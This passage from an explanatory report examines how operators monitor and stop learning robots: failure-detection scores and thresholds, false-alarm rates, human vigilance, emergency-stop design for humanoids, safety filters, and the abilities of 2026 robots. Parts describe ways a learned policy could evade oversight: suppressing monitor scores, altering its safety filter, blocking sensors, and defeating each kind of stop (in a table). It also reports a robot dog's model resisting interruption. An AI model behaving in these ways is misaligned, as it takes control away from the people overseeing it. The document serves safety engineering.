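Training pushes this sum up in failed runs and down in successful ones. The method relies on the finding that a policy's internal states often look alike when it is failing, even on different tasks.

A score can also measure how unfamiliar a robot's observations are. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, argue that nobody can collect examples of every possible failure. Even a single policy that puts a square on a peg might drop it early, drop it late, tilt it or never pick it up. Their method, FAIL-Detect, therefore learns only from successful runs. The best version learns to transform familiar observations into random noise of ordinary size. Unfamiliar observations produce unusually large outputs, and the score is the squared size of the output. This score can raise a false alarm when a robot is succeeding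 in an unfamiliar kitchen, and it can miss a failure in a familiar one.

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting the threshold. In its simplest form, engineers record the highest score in each of n successful runs. If they use 19 runs and the robot then completes another under the same conditions, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest peak. A threshold at the highest of the first 19 peaks therefore gives a false alarm in at most 1 of 20 new successful runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets its thresholds in this way. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below α in general, engineers put the n peaks in ascending order and take number

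k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. SAFE and FAIL-Detect use a threshold that changes during the task, because a score that is normal near the end may be worrying at the start.

This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, so even a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

### How well monitors work on real robots

Researchers often rate a monitor by the chance that it scores a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would give 50%. *SAFE* tested its monitor on a Franka arm doing 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each. The monitor reached 87% on tasks it had trained on and 64% on new ones. This drop is a particular problem for general robots, whose main selling point is that they can take on new tasks.

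Xu and colleagues report that the FAIL-Detect monitor had a balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on a two-armed robot that folded towels and cleaned up spills. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that the monitor catches and the share of successes that it does not flag. These figures use the best score for each setting, so an operator who has to choose a score in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

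Warning times are harder to judge. To evaluate SAFE, a person watched recordings of failed runs and marked when they would have taken over. The monitor often raised its alarm before that point, and in one simulated test it flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. But *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a detector can look fast by flagging every run immediately. The paper therefore compares detection times only among monitors that catch at least 40% of failures and raise no alarm on at least 40% of successes.

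Ahmed and colleagues tested MIND on a physical arm that had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot. Their best monitor caught 8 of 11 failures and raised a false alarm in one of eight successful attempts. The median alarm came two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, which was roughly when the mistake happened, since the operator usually stopped the arm about two seconds after something went wrong. The result is promising, but with only 11 failures, the true detection rate could be anywhere between about 39% and 94%. In a cup-stacking task, the monitor caught every failure on the second cup but none on the first, because attempts that failed on the first cup ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned.

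For some actions, such as pouring boiling water, an alarm at the moment of the mistake comes too late. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by predicting the situation a proposed action would lead to and scoring it before the robot acts. It reports a good balance of accuracy and timeliness in simulation and on real robots.

### When the robot no longer matches its calibration

The guarantee on false alarms depends on the assumption that a new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that shuffling their order would make no statistical difference. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changed surroundings can break this assumption.

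Tests show that alarm thresholds set under familiar conditions can be unreliable under new ones. SAFE set thresholds on known tasks and tried them on new ones, and false alarms exceeded the rate the thresholds were meant to guarantee in three of five benchmarks. In a spill-cleaning task, Xu and colleagues replaced the usual white or grey towel with a green one. With thresholds from familiar conditions, changes like this sometimes led the monitors to flag most runs, including nearly all the successful ones. Xu and colleagues add that many of these successful runs were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable.

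*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested the failure monitor SAFE on a real arm among clutter, new objects and changed lighting. The paper measured F1, which is high only if a monitor catches most failures and most of its alarms are real. With one policy, SAFE scored 0.41, while calling every run a failure would have scored 0.73 because most runs failed. The paper's own method adds runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to the monitor's training and calibration. This raised the score to 0.54, still below 0.73. With another policy, the method scored 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for always predicting failure.

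Learning in deployment breaks the assumption even if the kitchen stays the same, because the calibration runs came from a policy that the robot no longer uses. The internal signals that the monitor reads may also have changed meaning. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) replayed 434 recorded runs of four policies on real arms, switching the task or the policy version without signalling the change to the monitor. The chance that a monitor scored a failed run above a successful one fell from 62% to 54%. Each switch also brought in a policy with different parameters, which is a harsher change than one evening's practice would cause.

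One remedy is a monitor that also learns. After each run, it adjusts only its last layer, based on whether the run succeeded. After a switch to a new policy, it averaged 66%. It did no better than the frozen monitor in the first ten runs, but by runs 21 to 30 it reached 71%, compared with 51% for the frozen monitor. A new policy is therefore hardest to monitor just after it arrives, when the operator also knows least about it.

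The learning monitor did worse than the frozen one when nothing had changed (56% compared with 62%). It also requires the outcome of every run, but if an alarm stops the robot, nobody finds out whether the task would have failed. Jadhav and colleagues have not yet tried the monitor on a live robot.

Builders could make trouble harder to notice by penalizing the policy for alarms during training. The policy might then learn to keep the monitor's score low without making fewer mistakes.

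### Why most alarms are false

He and colleagues note that the rarity of dangerous cases makes it difficult to catch most of them without also flagging many harmless ones. Suppose a fleet of 10,000 household robots does 100,000 tasks a day, and 0.1% of these end in a dangerous failure. A monitor catches 90% of the dangerous failures and wrongly flags 5% of the other tasks. This is better than any of the real-robot results above. Each day it produces

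- 100 × 0.9 = 90 true alarms
- 99,900 × 0.05 = 4,995 false alarms

The share of alarms that are real is 90 / 5,085, or about 1.8%. The monitor also misses ten dangerous failures a day.

For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. Guaranteeing that rate with the simple conformal method would take at least 1,100 successful calibration runs for each version of the policy, and the higher threshold would probably miss more failures. The operator could instead send every flagged task to a second monitor. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would leave 81 true alarms and about 250 false ones, so roughly a quarter would be real. But two monitors that read the same cameras are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

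An operator can sometimes manage even when few alarms are real. If checking an alarm took two minutes, 22 people working eight-hour shifts could check all 5,085. A false alarm may also cause little disruption if the robot can pause safely. But each household would have a false alarm about every two days, and some owners would probably switch the monitor off.

### The people who answer the alarms

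The best figures on how many machines one person can supervise come from driverless cars. In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. In 2023 its former rival Cruise reported one for every 15 to 20 cars and said its cars needed help 2–4% of the time.

If each car needed help 3% of the time, an assistant with 20 cars would have an average of 0.6 cars needing help at any moment. If the cars got into difficulty independently, two or more would need the assistant at once about 12% of the time. A shared pool of assistants can handle these overlaps, but not a problem that affects the whole fleet. When a power cut disabled traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars sent requests for confirmation before crossing junctions. The requests piled up, and some cars added to the congestion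 while they waited.

These ratios are possible because the cars usually request help, so the assistants don't have to watch every car all the time. The ratios don't show that one person could supervise 43 robots and notice a mistake by one that hadn't requested help.

A person who gets an alarm also needs time to understand what is happening. In a driving simulator study published in 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked drivers to take back control from an automated car when there was no emergency. The drivers took from about 2 to 26 seconds. An operator supervising dozens of robots would first have to open the right camera view and work out what the robot was doing. Two seconds of warning, as in the stove test, would rarely be enough, which supports Wiener's worry about machines too fast to supervise. A warning this short is mainly useful if it triggers an automatic stop.

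Attention also declines when little happens. In experiments the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and 26% in the second. People also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for certain objects missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If reviewers of the fleet's alarms also missed 30%, they would dismiss 27 of the 90 real alarms each day, and only 63 of the 100 dangerous failures would get a response. This is only a rough indication, because reviewing robot alarms differs from searching images in a laboratory.

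An operator can miss trouble even when supervising only one machine. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at her phone. US accident investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also criticised Uber for doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Barrett and colleagues describe a distinction between active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human control, and passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. An operator who routinely dismisses alarms without reading them has lost control in the passive sense, even if the robot would obey every command.

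### Competent work towards the wrong goal

Monitors are weakest at catching a robot that competently carries out the wrong action. In the tests of SAFE, FAIL-Detect and MIND, a failure meant that the robot didn't complete its task. But a tidying robot that throws away a family photograph has completed its task by the standard it was trained on. It moves smoothly, its situation is familiar, and its internal state probably looks like that of any other successful run, so a monitor that compares it with past successes is unlikely to raise an alarm.

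If people labelled such runs as failures, a monitor like SAFE might learn to recognise them, provided that the policy's internal state differs between a photograph and an old receipt. But somebody would have to notice the problem first. MIND has a similar limit because it can report only concepts that people listed in advance. If the list included "hand near the stop button", that feature could help operators investigate resistance. It would show that the policy had detected the hand, but not how the policy would respond.

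Random checks of outcomes can find mistakes that look like normal work. Suppose one in a hundred things a robot throws away matters to somebody. A person who examines 300 randomly chosen items from the bin has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that matters. But the person has to know what the household values and look before the bin is emptied.

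## What it takes to stop a robot safely

Once a person or a monitor detects trouble, the robot has to stop without hurting anybody. Engineers aim for a safe state, in which the stopped robot can't harm anyone. They have long had reliable ways to reach one with machines bolted to a factory floor, but these methods don't carry over to robots that walk.

### The emergency stop

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises them.

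- Category 0: the motors lose power immediately. This is an uncontrolled stop.
- Category 1: the motors keep their power until they have brought the machine to a halt, and then lose it.
- Category 2: the motors bring the machine to a halt and keep their power afterwards.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, according to *Safety of machinery*, iTeh Standards' summary of the 2006 edition of the emergency-stop standard ISO 13850. A category 2 stop leaves the motors powered, so a faulty controller could set them moving again. The emergency stop command stays in force until somebody resets it by hand, and resetting it must not restart the machine.

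Sensors can also stop a machine automatically. ManualsLib's *Product manual* lists an emergency stop on ABB's IRC5 controller for industrial arms, as well as inputs for protective stops, which a device that detects people can trigger. Both the emergency and protective inputs can start a category 0 or category 1 stop. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* describes the emergency stop as a backup, not a primary means of reducing risk.

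Cutting the power works well for a bolted-down robot arm because its brakes then hold the joints still. But the arm can stop in a bad position. If it freezes while pouring from a kettle, the boiling water keeps running, so a safe stop has to tilt the kettle upright first. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends testing for such problems by withdrawing a robot's permission to act at random moments and comparing what the robot then does with an approved plan.

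### Why a walking robot can't simply lose power

A humanoid stays upright only by constantly correcting its balance, so engineers have to assume that it will fall over if its joints are locked. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineering body IEEE, points out that braked, unpowered joints are a conventional safe state for a fixed arm but not for a humanoid.

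Humanoids are also getting heavier. The average model in the study group's data weighed 66 kg. In July 2026, Mint reported that some were approaching 200 pounds (about 90 kg). Two months later Agility Robotics, an American maker of warehouse humanoids, unveiled Digit 5. It is nearly six feet tall and weighs 284 pounds (129 kg), according to *Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026).

A short calculation shows how dangerous such a fall could be. If a uniform, rigid pole of length L topples from upright without slipping, its top hits the ground at a speed of

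√(3gL)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². For a pole 1.8 metres long this is about 7.3 m/s, or 26 km/h, nearly five times a brisk walking pace. A humanoid with locked joints would fall somewhat like the pole, while one with limp joints would crumple. Either could trap a child or a pet underneath.

In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, the technology chief of Fort Robotics argues that a category 0 stop can make a walking humanoid more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. His company sells safety controllers, but Prather and Keller reach a similar conclusion. They note that most safety standards say a stop must not create new hazards, and that a humanoid can create one even by trying to keep its balance, for example if it throws out an arm. False alarms are also more harmful as a result, because each one may end in a fall.

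Makers told Mint that they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid robot. This is reassuring, but it is limited evidence about robots working close to people. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports, for example, that earlier versions of Agility's Digit robot had to work behind physical barriers.

### Kneeling, collapsing and rolling

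One way to stop a robot safely is to keep its power on until it reaches a stable position. On an earlier version of Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit, the emergency stop button starts a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot can halt without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. When people come close, Digit 5 can also avoid them, stand still or sit down. Türkiye Gazetesi's *İnsan yaklaşınca irkilen robot tanıtıldı* explains that this is a programmed safety response, although Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026) compares it to cowering.

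A robot can kneel only if its legs work and it has enough time. The founder of the German company Neura Robotics told Mint that if a knee joint on the company's 176-pound (80 kg) humanoid, 4NE1, stops responding and the robot can't recover its balance, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building. This keeps the fall close to the robot's feet, but it doesn't protect someone kneeling there.

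Dexmate, a company near San Francisco, avoids the problem by putting its robots on wheels, with the battery and electronics in the base. A braking robot on a level floor won't tip forward as long as

l > h × a / g

where l is the horizontal distance from its centre of mass to its front wheels, h is the height of the centre of mass, and a is the braking rate. At 3 m/s², a robot with its centre of mass 90 cm up needs its front wheels at least 28 cm ahead of that point. If the centre of mass is only 40 cm up, 12 cm is enough. Such a robot can lose power without falling over, but it can't climb stairs.

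### A standard for robots that have to balance

Prather and Keller found that existing safety standards mostly assume a robot has a fixed or naturally stable base. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is therefore writing a new standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. Mint reported in July 2026 that the expert panel expected to publish it by mid-2028. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* reported that in September it was still under committee review and had not yet gone to a vote of 89 member countries.

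Agility plans to give its first customers access to Digit 5 by mid-2027 and to sell it more widely by the end of that year, so robots without cages may reach factories before the standard is in place. The company is helping to write the standard, and it has both useful experience to contribute and an interest in the outcome.

The draft ISO standard won't cover the kitchen robot, because it applies only to workplaces that bar or restrict public access. It leaves household robots to other standards, such as ISO 13482 for personal care robots. Prather and Keller observe that ISO 13482 requires makers to minimise mechanical instability but doesn't address robots that balance themselves.

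### How far a robot travels before it stops

A robot moving at speed v keeps going while a person or a monitor reacts, and then needs more room to brake. If the reaction takes t seconds and the robot brakes at a steady rate a, the total distance is

s = v × t + v² / (2a)

Suppose a robot walks at 1.5 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s². Braking alone takes 0.375 m. If a person needs 1.5 seconds to react, the robot travels

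1.5 × 1.5 + 0.375 ≈ 2.6 m

If a monitor starts the braking after 0.1 seconds, it travels

1.5 × 0.1 + 0.375 ≈ 0.5 m

The person in this example is already paying attention. The slowest drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator took about 26 seconds to take back control, and in that time the robot would walk 39 metres.

The distance also has to allow for how fast people move. ISO 13855, a standard on where to place protective devices, gives methods for calculating it. If somebody walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, they need to be about 1.4 m away when the danger arises for the monitor to prevent a collision. If the robot relies on a person pressing the stop button instead, the distance needed is 5.6 m.

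These figures apply only if the robot stays on its feet. Prather and Keller suggest, only as an illustration, a protective zone around a humanoid, with a radius equal to the robot's height. For a robot 1.8 m tall, adding this to the monitor's half a metre gives 2.3 m, even if the person stands still. Most of that distance comes from the robot's height, so a faster monitor could reduce it by at most another 15 cm.

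### A simple controller that can overrule a learned one

Nobody can check every response of a large learned policy, but engineers can often check a much simpler controller. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs the two. In a 2001 article, Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, whose flight computers had a sophisticated main controller and a simpler backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

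A learned policy performs the robot's task, a simple fallback controller can bring the robot to a safe state, and a switch decides which of them has control. The switch has to hand control to the fallback while the fallback can still succeed. Before the robot carries out each command from the policy, the switch predicts the situation that would follow. If the fallback could still reach a safe state from there, the command goes ahead. If not, the fallback takes over immediately, while it can still bring the robot to a safe state.

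For a walking robot, the switch could use a rough rule about where the next foot has to land. If the centre of mass stays at height z, then to come to rest the robot has to place a foot about

v × √(z / g)

ahead of it. With z at 0.9 m and a speed of 1.5 m/s, this is 45 cm. If the fallback can reliably place a foot 60 cm ahead, it can stop the robot from speeds of up to about 2 m/s, so the switch must take control before the policy goes any faster. Prather and Keller list a closely related quantity, the capture point, among the measures of stability that a standard could adopt.

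Simplex suits a bolted-down arm well, because the arm's fallback can be little more than a set of brakes. A humanoid's fallback has to keep the robot balanced on a wet floor with a box in its arms, which is much harder to verify. Digit's onboard safety controller meets performance level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. At this level, a safety function has a dangerous failure less than once in a million hours. But Prather and Keller argue that hourly failure rates don't describe falls well, because a fall depends on what the robot is doing and can happen without any part failing. They also found no standard test for a safety function that keeps a robot balanced.

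### Keeping the robot inside a safe set

A control barrier function corrects the learned policy's commands only as far as safety requires, so the robot can keep working. Engineers first choose a function h that is positive when the robot is safely within its limits and zero at the edge. The robot's safe set consists of all the situations in which h is at least zero. A filter between the policy and the motors then allows only commands that satisfy

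dh/dt ≥ −α × h

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the engineers choose. The closer the robot gets to the edge, the more slowly it may approach it, and at the edge it may not go any further. If the robot starts inside the safe set and the condition always holds, then

h(t) ≥ h(0) × e^(−αt)

The right-hand side never falls below zero, so the robot never leaves the safe set.

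Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 m away from a person who is standing still. If d is the distance between them in metres, then h = d − 0.5. When the robot approaches at speed v, h falls at the same rate, so the condition becomes

v ≤ α × (d − 0.5)

With α set to 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1.5 m/s from 2 m away, up to 0.5 m/s from 1 m away, and not at all from 0.5 m away. If the policy commands 1.2 m/s from 1 m away, the filter reduces the speed to 0.5 m/s, but it leaves a command of 0.3 m/s unchanged.

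If the person walks towards the robot at speed w, the limit becomes

v ≤ α × (d − 0.5) − w

When the distance is 1 m and w is 1 m/s, the robot's velocity v can be at most −0.5 m/s, so the robot has to back away. If there is a wall behind it, no possible command satisfies the condition.

A real robot also can't change its speed instantly, so engineers can include the braking distance in the function:

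h = d − 0.5 − v² / (2a)

At 1.5 m/s, with braking at 3 m/s², the robot then has to start full braking by the time the person is 0.875 m away. If somebody steps around a corner 0.8 m away, h is already negative and the guarantee doesn't apply. Even if the robot brakes at once, it stops a little over 0.4 m from the person. The operator could prevent this by making the robot walk more slowly near corners.

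### Why the limit survives learning, and where it fails

The proof relies on h, the filter, and how the robot responds to commands, but assumes nothing about how the policy chooses those commands. Even if the policy has learned the wrong goal, or learned something new since yesterday, the filter corrects any command that breaks the condition before it reaches the motors. The filter can therefore limit what the robot does without anyone having to predict it.

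Learning can still change how the robot responds to commands. If the robot learns to carry heavier boxes and can then brake at only 2 m/s², its braking distance from 1.5 m/s rises from 0.375 m to 0.56 m. The filter needs the current load as an input, or must be designed for the heaviest load. He and colleagues object more generally that control barrier functions depend on explicit assumptions about the environment. They consider it impractical to prove a complex robot safe in every situation, and prefer to prove that its overall risk is below a threshold.

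Some harms can't be written as distances or forces. A filter can keep a robot half a metre from a person, but it has no measurement that distinguishes a family photograph from an old receipt. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* points out that keeping a distance is also of limited use for a robot whose job is to handle things. A robot that helps somebody out of bed has to touch them. Engineers can limit the force of contact instead, but Prather and Keller say that the existing limits apply to single arms and that nobody yet knows the right ones for humanoids.

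A simple speed rule is easy to verify, but the filter also depends on its sensors. If they overestimate the distance to a person by 0.6 m, the filter will still let the robot in the first example move at 0.1 m/s when it touches the person. If they miss the person completely, the filter does nothing. Digit 5 uses AI to detect people, so part of its safety system is learned. When a learned model supplies the distance, the filter's guarantee is only as reliable as that model. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* says that makers need to measure how often such models fail and watch for changes in their performance after deployment.

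The proof also assumes that the learner can't alter the filter. That assumption could fail if both run on the same computer and the robot writes its own skills, because a new skill might change α, the minimum distance or the filter's code. Running the filter on a separate controller that the policy has no permission to change prevents this. Even then, a robot might learn to hold a tray in front of the sensor that detects people, so the controller should stop the robot whenever that sensor is blocked.

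### Where to put the stop

An operator can stop a robot at several points between the model and the motors. These stopping points differ most in what happens when a connection fails.

| Where the stop acts | What happens if the link is lost | How a learned policy might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware on the robot | The stop still works | By keeping people away from the button |
| The robot's own software | A button on the robot still works, but remote commands don't arrive | By changing or blocking the program |
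| A radio link | The robot stops by itself or carries on without a remote stop, depending on its design | By moving out of range |
| The servers that run its model | New movements stop arriving, but the robot may finish those it already has | By also running on other computers |

A hardware stop is the most dependable, but someone may have to walk up to a heavy, out-of-control machine to press it. A software stop is more flexible because it can make the robot put down a kettle or choose a good place to kneel. But it fails if the program crashes, and a policy with access to the program could interfere with it. The resistance seen in Palisade's robot dog makes such interference a particular concern.

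The location of the safety controller matters. Agility first added one outside its robot Digit, which fell over when communication with the controller failed. The company then put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, so that Digit comes to a controlled halt if it loses the connection.

Radio stops often use a heartbeat, a signal that the transmitter repeats many times a second. If the robot carries on when the signal disappears, its operator may not discover that the stop button doesn't work until they need it, as may have happened with the humanoid that thrashed on the floor in Beijing. Making the robot stop whenever the signal disappears avoids this problem, but a poor connection will then keep interrupting its work.

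Suppose the transmitter sends 20 signals a second and each has a 1% chance of getting lost, independently of the others. A robot that stops after three missing signals in a row will stop needlessly about once every 14 hours. If it waits for five, it will stop needlessly only about once in 16 years of continuous operation, but it will react 0.1 seconds later and walk another 15 cm. Real radio losses often come in bursts, so needless stops would be more common than this.

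Stopping the model at its servers helps when a problem affects a whole fleet, but it doesn't directly stop any robot from moving. A robot can still carry out the next few movements it has already received, and its balance may depend on a separate onboard network. Someone also has to find every server involved. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* says that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so they can't be shut down from a single place. It also describes OpenAI's emergency procedure, in which staff have to pause an agent's activity unless they identify the alarm as false within 30 minutes. A robot walking at 1.5 m/s could cover 2.7 km in that time.

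## How far the robots of 2026 meet the conditions

How much an operator needs monitors and stops depends on what robots can already do without help. Parada (2026) observes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that most robots still follow fixed programs or are steered remotely by a person, and do narrow, repetitive work. General-purpose robots are a small group at the front of the field. Nearly all the figures about them come from their makers or the makers' business partners, so the figures probably show the robots at their best.

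### Unfamiliar tasks and unfamiliar homes

In Physical Intelligence's own tests of its model π0.7, Ai and colleagues found that the model often succeeded in more than 90% of attempts at tasks from its training data, and in 60–80% of attempts at new tasks or at familiar tasks on a new robot. Some of the new tasks were short, such as pressing the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker and wiping a pair of headphones. Longer tasks of up to five minutes, such as the one with the air fryer, needed spoken coaching.

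The need for coaching is a weaker limit than it seems, because this kind of robot can gain a skill from a person who only talks to it. Ai and colleagues used the spoken instructions from coaching sessions to train a planner, which then gave the instructions itself. On five unfamiliar tasks, the robot did about as well alone as it had with a coach, although nobody had recorded new movements for it.

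The company tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. The robot received 14 sequences of three to six instructions for tasks such as tidying, using furniture and cleaning up spills. It followed most of them and did much better than the company's earlier models. Six rooms are a small sample, though, and none of the sequences required the robot to decide for itself what the household needed.

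Some of the remaining failures come from the robot's body rather than its policy. π0.7 succeeded in 80% of its attempts to fold T-shirts with an industrial robot. Ten people with an average of 375 hours of experience in steering robots, who had never folded shirts with that machine, succeeded in 80.6%. The people who recorded the original demonstrations, on a smaller robot, had often tilted the gripper to pick up the cloth. On the larger robot, π0.7 gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited the longer arms better. This shows that a frozen policy can produce movements that nobody demonstrated.

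Another of the company's tests reversed the usual table-clearing chore by having the robot put the dishes in the trash and the trash in the bin for dishes. Earlier models struggled because their training data always showed the opposite, but π0.7 did far better. An operator can redirect a robot more easily if it follows instructions rather than habit, but the old habit would also have protected the dishes from a careless or malicious instruction.

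Google DeepMind claims on its product page, *Gemini Robotics 2*, that its model can complete tasks it hasn't been trained on. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports the company's own charts, in which success rates vary widely by task. A humanoid with five-fingered hands unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but installed one in only 36%. It managed a ziplock bag in 40% of attempts and a dustpan in 32%. A two-armed robot with simple grippers did better, with 74.2% on general picking and placing and 89.6% on precise insertion, but the tasks were different, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the hands. The release contained no independent test results, according to Humanoid Guide.

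The smaller version of the model, which runs on the robot itself, has clearer limits. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) reports that the model has a limited ability to generalise to tasks unlike those in its training data. After developers adapted it to two new kinds of robot, its success rates were 53.3% on one and 75.6% on the other.

By these figures, the best robots have a modest form of general learning. They can attempt many tasks that nobody trained them to do, but they fail more often than most people would accept from a household appliance.

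### How long robots work without help

A robot can work for a long time without carrying out a long plan. Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoid robots complete 24-hour nonstop sorting run* reports Figure AI's claim that three of its humanoids sorted packages for more than 24 hours without remote steering. Each package was a short task that didn't depend on how the robot had handled the previous one.

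Figure AI's longest industrial deployment was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg. According to *Figure AI*, a profile by the investor-research firm Sacra, the company's earlier humanoid worked there for 11 months and loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours of runtime, an average of about one part every 50 seconds. Sacra also says that the robot worked ten-hour shifts daily. Ten hours every weekday for 11 months would be about 2,400 hours, so either the robot missed many shifts or the runtime covers only part of each one.

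Single tasks last minutes rather than hours. Figure AI showed a humanoid unloading and reloading a dishwasher for four minutes without human intervention. Parada describes plans that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a memory system that it says lets robots do complex tasks lasting more than ten minutes.

The length of a task matters because the further ahead a robot plans, the more of its plan an interruption can disrupt. A policy that deals with one car part at a time gains little from protecting its work on the next thousand. But robots can also resist interruption during short tasks, as the model controlling Palisade's robot dog did when it only had to finish patrolling a room.

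### How much work people still do remotely

Physical Intelligence (2026) includes accounts from two companies that run robots on its models. Weave Robotics' robots fold laundry in a San Francisco laundromat, and Ultra's pack online orders in warehouses. Both companies employ people who take over remotely when a robot gets stuck or does poor work. One of Ultra's robots worked a full shift with 96.4% autonomy. A co-founder of Physical Intelligence put the laundry robot's autonomy at 92% (RoboHorizon, *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials*, 2026).

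If these percentages refer to working time, the packing robot needed help for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift, and the laundry robot for about 38 minutes. One person could then cover at most 27 packing robots or 12 laundry robots, and fewer in practice because some requests for help would overlap.

These companies keep people on hand because their robots still make mistakes, and those people also provide some supervision. Someone who opens the camera view to rescue a stuck robot may notice other problems. As the robots improve, people will open the view less often, even though the remaining mistakes may be the hardest to notice. A high autonomy figure also leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed.

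Home robots are at an earlier stage. The California company 1X sells a humanoid called NEO for about $20,000. In May, heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reported that 1X planned the first private deliveries by the end of the year. eWeek's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* says that people will partly control the first robots remotely. OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* says that customers can book a 1X employee to steer the robot through tasks it can't yet do, and that the company hasn't specified which functions will be fully autonomous.

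This arrangement makes it unclear who the operator is. During a booked session, a trained person watches through the robot's cameras and can stop it. At other times the owner may be responsible for supervising it, but the owner has less training and may be asleep.

### Whether robots change in use

Commercial robots change often, but mostly through updates from their makers. Sacra reports that Figure AI sends new capabilities to its deployed robots every week, and that 40 of its current humanoids now work at the Spartanburg plant. If all 40 work ten hours a day, five days a week, each weekly version runs for a total of 2,000 hours before the next replaces it. Even 2,000 hours without a dangerous failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that such failures occur less than about once every 670 hours. The company may also have evidence from simulations and tests.

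Data from the robots' own work also goes into these updates. Ultra says each human intervention produces data for the next model. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's data to the early stage of its training, the laundry robot needed half as many interventions per load and had 42% fewer consecutive missed grasps. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to keep collecting this data and to update often.

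Robots that change their own parameters while working are still mostly in research and supervised trials, such as AgiBot's practising fleets. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a method that improves precise movements through trial and error with a few hours of data. 1X claims in a press release that its robot NEO is "starting to learn on its own", and says it can generate and carry out actions in countless situations. A robot with frozen parameters could also do this if its training had been broad enough, so the press release isn't good evidence that NEO's parameters change in customers' homes.

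### How many robots share a model

Where companies give numbers for their fleets of general robots, the fleets are small. BMW's Spartanburg plant has 40 humanoids, and if all of them had a wrong goal, the staff could switch them off by hand in an afternoon. Ultra says it is "scaling toward hundreds of deployments" across the United States. Waymo has a much larger fleet of about 3,000 driverless cars, but they aren't general robots because they only drive.

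However, a model can spread beyond one maker's robots. Humanoid Guide reports that Google DeepMind ran the same trained parameters on a humanoid with two different types of hand and on a two-armed robot with grippers. TNW's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* mentions more than 100 trusted testers. Outside developers also adapt Physical Intelligence's hosted models to their own robots. Robots at two unrelated companies may therefore share a weakness, although the adaptation could remove it from one of them.

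Limits on hardware may slow this spread. TNW notes that many of the robot bodies that could run such software come from China, and that the United States has moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots.

### Access to networks and tools

Robots already meet this condition, at least where they use a general planner. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind planner that can call web search and any other function a developer defines. It also uses the robot's movements as tools. In one demonstration, it controlled Boston Dynamics' robot dog, Spot, through its existing software commands and had it fetch a snack. The planner can also work out the next step while the robot is still carrying out the current one. 1X's robot NEO uses a mixture of OpenAI's models and 1X's own, according to eWeek.

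Developers choose which tools a robot's planner can use, so they can limit its access. A planner that can search the web and move an arm has fewer ways to cause trouble than one that can also send email, spend money or install software. Google DeepMind's on-device model can run without a network connection and produces only movements. A robot running on this model alone would have very few ways to affect anything beyond its physical reach, but it would lack the planner that makes robots useful for longer jobs.

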